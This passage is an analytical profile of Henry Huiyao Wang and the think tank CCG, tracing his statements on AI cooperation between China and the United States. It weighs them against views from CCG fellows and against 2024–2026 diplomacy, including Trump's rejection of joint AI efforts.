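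Wang praised the visa, again taking the government's side on a subject he had worked on since before he founded CCG. The New York Times' *China Wants Foreign Scientists. The Public Says No, Thanks* reported that social media users called him a race traitor in posts shared thousands of times. The visa was due to come into use on October 1 but did not. The Jamestown Foundation's *Talent Policies Drive Tech Race While Party Courts Sinologists* noted that officials had not explained the delay and suggested that the backlash might have contributed to it.

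## How artificial intelligence entered Wang's agenda

Wang discusses artificial intelligence (AI) partly in terms of the international competition for scientists and engineers, which the K visa is part of. He also treats AI as a global problem, like climate change, on which China and the United States should cooperate. He has said far less about AI than about trade or migration, and CCG's more detailed material on it comes from other people.

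### First statements

Wang's earliest clear statement on AI appears to be a mid-May 2024 column in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, though he may have raised the subject earlier, particularly in Chinese. American and Chinese officials had just held their first government talks on AI, in Geneva on May 14. In the column, Wang called for the two countries to work out international norms and standards for developing and using AI, and said bilateral agreements on "AI ethics and safety protocols" could help reduce the risks.

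AI was one of several subjects Wang raised. He put peace first, with Gaza and Ukraine in mind, then climate change. He was more specific about climate than about AI, suggesting that funding go to renewable energy research, that green technology be shared and that developing countries get financial and technical help. He named no particular danger from AI, and he did not explain what a safety protocol would require or who would check that both sides kept to it. He was probably following the two governments, whose officials had already raised AI, when he added it to his existing case for cooperation.

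A year later he discussed AI in terms of trade and talent. The Wire China, an online magazine about China's economy, interviewed him in New York after he led a delegation of Chinese scholars to the United States in April 2025. President Trump had just announced sweeping tariffs, and Wang argued that China had not cheated the United States. He said Americans had chosen to leave heavy manufacturing for more advanced fields such as AI, which they dominated. He added that they drew talent from all over the world, and he put the Chinese share of AI talent in the United States at 30 percent. He concluded that each country should enjoy its comparative advantage, that is, concentrate on what it does relatively well and buy the rest.

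In the same interview he predicted that tariffs might slow China briefly but would raise its share of world trade in the long run, citing AI chips, green cars and solar panels as examples. Asked about weak consumer spending in China, he pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and to hospitals and factories adopting AI. He did not discuss AI's risks.

These arguments are hard to reconcile. If Americans have a comparative advantage in AI, China should be content to buy American AI and sell cars. But Wang was clearly pleased that Chinese companies were making their own AI chips and models, which compete directly with American ones. Vandaele later pressed him on the same difficulty with cars and machinery.

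### "Beyond Blocs"

Wang's idea of issue-based cooperation can connect AI to the rest of his work. He set out the idea in Foreign Policy in February 2026, and CCG's newsletter Pekingnology carried the full text as *Henry Huiyao Wang on Beyond Blocs*.

He began with the leaders of France, South Korea, Ireland, Canada and Britain, who had all visited Beijing in recent months. He argued that for much of the post-Cold War period, a belief in shared values had kept Western countries together even when their material interests differed. They had been moving toward a common policy of isolating China. That unity ended once Washington started attacking Europe instead of rallying it, and Canada, Britain and the European Union began to deal with China on their own terms. Wang had made a similar point about middle powers on CGTN in January, without mentioning AI.

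Wang expected European countries to work with Beijing on some problems and oppose it on others. He did not think they would change sides, because they keep their security ties with the United States and still disagree with China about market access and industrial policy. His main example was the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that Washington once led and middle powers now run. Britain has joined, China has applied and the European Union wants closer ties. In Wang's account, rules and mutual economic interest shape the agreement more than ideology does.

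Wang mentioned AI once, alongside supply chains and health security, as a field that generates its own "constellations of cooperation". He did not say which countries would cooperate on AI or what they would do.

Issue-based cooperation on AI would presumably let governments that disagree about Taiwan or tariffs agree on how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Countries would join for the tests, whatever their alliances. Another group might set technical standards, and a country could join one group without joining the other. The advantage is that countries could work on a specific danger without waiting for their overall relations to improve.

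The comparison with trade has a serious weakness, though. Members of a trade agreement gain from it even if a large economy stays out, but an AI safety agreement gives much less protection without a country that builds the most powerful systems, because an accident or attack involving those systems could still reach its members. An agreement on the most dangerous systems would need both the United States and China, whose governments deeply distrust each other. Wang was writing mainly about Europe and the middle powers, which have more freedom to choose partners issue by issue.

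AI is also hard to separate from security. The same chips can serve commercial and military systems, which is partly why the United States restricts their export to China. A European government that relies on American protection may be unable to treat AI as a separate issue. Wang acknowledged Europe's security ties to the United States but did not consider what happens when Washington treats AI as part of them.

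He ended the essay by naming climate change and human development as problems that a world without blocs could handle better. He did not list AI among them, and he did not discuss how it might cause harm anywhere in the essay. Wang also argued in China's favor by contrasting Beijing's stability with an increasingly transactional Washington. According to the note under the essay, he often advises the Chinese government.

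### AI at CCG

CCG has given AI more attention than Wang has in his own writing. In November 2025 it held the annual forum of its Global Young Leaders Dialogue in Beijing, with support from the talent and foreign affairs offices of Haidian, the district where the Zhongguancun technology hub began. At the invitation of Wang and Miao, Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu who now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, gave a keynote speech on "AI for Better".

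In CCG's excerpts from the speech, Zhang spoke mostly about the benefits of AI. He said driverless cars had proved 17 times safer than human drivers over 200 million kilometers. He also described a virtual hospital at Tsinghua where AI programs play the doctors, nurses and patients. Its AI doctors had reached 92 percent accuracy on a benchmark based on the American medical licensing examination, and he put the average for licensed doctors at 65 percent.

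Zhang, who works with other leading scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, then said that the risk was real, especially as AI spreads from the digital world into the physical and biological ones. He said it called for "specific and very prompt measures". He also expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks, to arrive in digital form, probably in less than five years. He stressed that this was a personal view.

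Zhang thought the United States was ahead in chips, while China was well ahead in electricity supply and probably ahead in applications. He thought that AI was "not a zero-sum game" and that everyone could win. Wang says something similar about trade, but Zhang put much more weight on danger than Wang did in either the 2024 column or "Beyond Blocs".

In *Global cooperation key to regulating AI*, an August article for China Daily, CCG senior fellow Harvey Dzodin (2025) supported a global AI organization that Premier Li Qiang had proposed in Shanghai the month before. Dzodin likened it to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954 to restore peaceful scientific cooperation after the war. CERN now has 25 member states, and he admired it for governing by consensus, rotating its leadership and making decisions openly. He guessed that Chinese officials had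 probably considered the same precedent. He called the Trump administration's AI plan, published a few days before Li's speech, an "irresponsible political diatribe".

CERN is a good model for shared research but a weak one for regulation, and Dzodin wanted both. Its members pay together for machines that few of them could afford alone, and they publish the results, but they do not inspect one another's laboratories or stop one another from building anything. The most powerful AI models mostly belong to competing companies, and governments see military value in them. An AI regulator would therefore have to examine systems that their owners want to keep secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is a closer model for regulation.

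Donald Lewis, a nonresident fellow at CCG, is more interested in building AI together. In *Calls grow for cooperation on AI safety guardrails*, Zhu (2026) reported in April that Lewis saw plenty of room for China and the United States to do so, perhaps for decades. Lewis thought they could build on Silicon Valley's long dealings with Chinese technology companies, and he found energy an especially promising area. He also said that other countries lag far behind these two, which makes coalitions of middle powers look less useful for AI than for trade.

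CCG's newsletters also introduce English-speaking readers to other Chinese specialists. In the summer of 2026, Pekingnology presented an interview with Xue Lan, a prominent Tsinghua scholar of AI governance, about the risks of AI and China's responsibility for governing it. The views are Xue's own, and Pekingnology's editor, Zichen Wang, tells readers that CCG takes no position on the issues the newsletter covers.

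### Trump's refusal and Wang's case for cooperation

After Geneva, the two governments held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start one, and China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement the following week, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. China was also promoting the World AI Cooperation Organization, which grew out of Li's proposal. An opinion article in China Daily listed its goals as matching supply and demand for AI across borders, helping poorer countries build their own capacity and coordinating governance. When Xi visited the White House in September, he said that AI must always stay under human control, while Trump resisted limits (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Two days later Trump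 ruled out combining the two countries' efforts, telling reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Yet the White House had just announced further talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, both of which China's State Council confirmed, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

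Wang does not appear to have replied to Trump in public, and his 2024 column addresses only part of what Trump said. Trump objected that a country in the lead has no reason to open its technology to a rival. That objection applies much more to the joint development Lewis hopes for than to the norms and safety protocols Wang asked for, because two countries can agree on norms and protocols while keeping their models secret. The same is true of an incident channel, and Trump's own government had accepted one.

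But Trump also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and he compared fears about AI to hoaxes. Wang's column doesn't answer that, since he assumed that both governments wanted to reduce the risks. His warning about tariffs comes closer to an answer. If shutting China out only slows it briefly, the American lead in AI will shrink, and Washington would do better to negotiate while it still has a lead. Wang has not drawn this conclusion about AI. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* gives it some support, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index to say that American companies have only a narrow lead, although they still dominate the production of advanced AI chips. But a narrow lead doesn't show that American restrictions helped China catch up.

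Officials could put little of what Wang has said about AI into practice. He has called for safety protocols, but he does not seem to have said which models governments should test, who should run the tests or what should happen when a model fails. He has predicted that China will gain ground on chips, without suggesting terms on which Washington might relax its export controls. He appears to have said nothing about military uses of AI, although President Biden and Xi reached a narrow agreement even there in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

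Wang can be quite specific on other subjects. In the 2025 interview he proposed a United Nations peace summit with Ukraine, Russia, the European Union, the United States and the other permanent members of the Security Council. In a 2026 article listed in Pekingnology's *Sitemap* (2026), he suggested that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin meet in Shenzhen. He has spent his career on trade, talent and diplomacy, and may prefer to leave the technical side of AI to people like Zhang.
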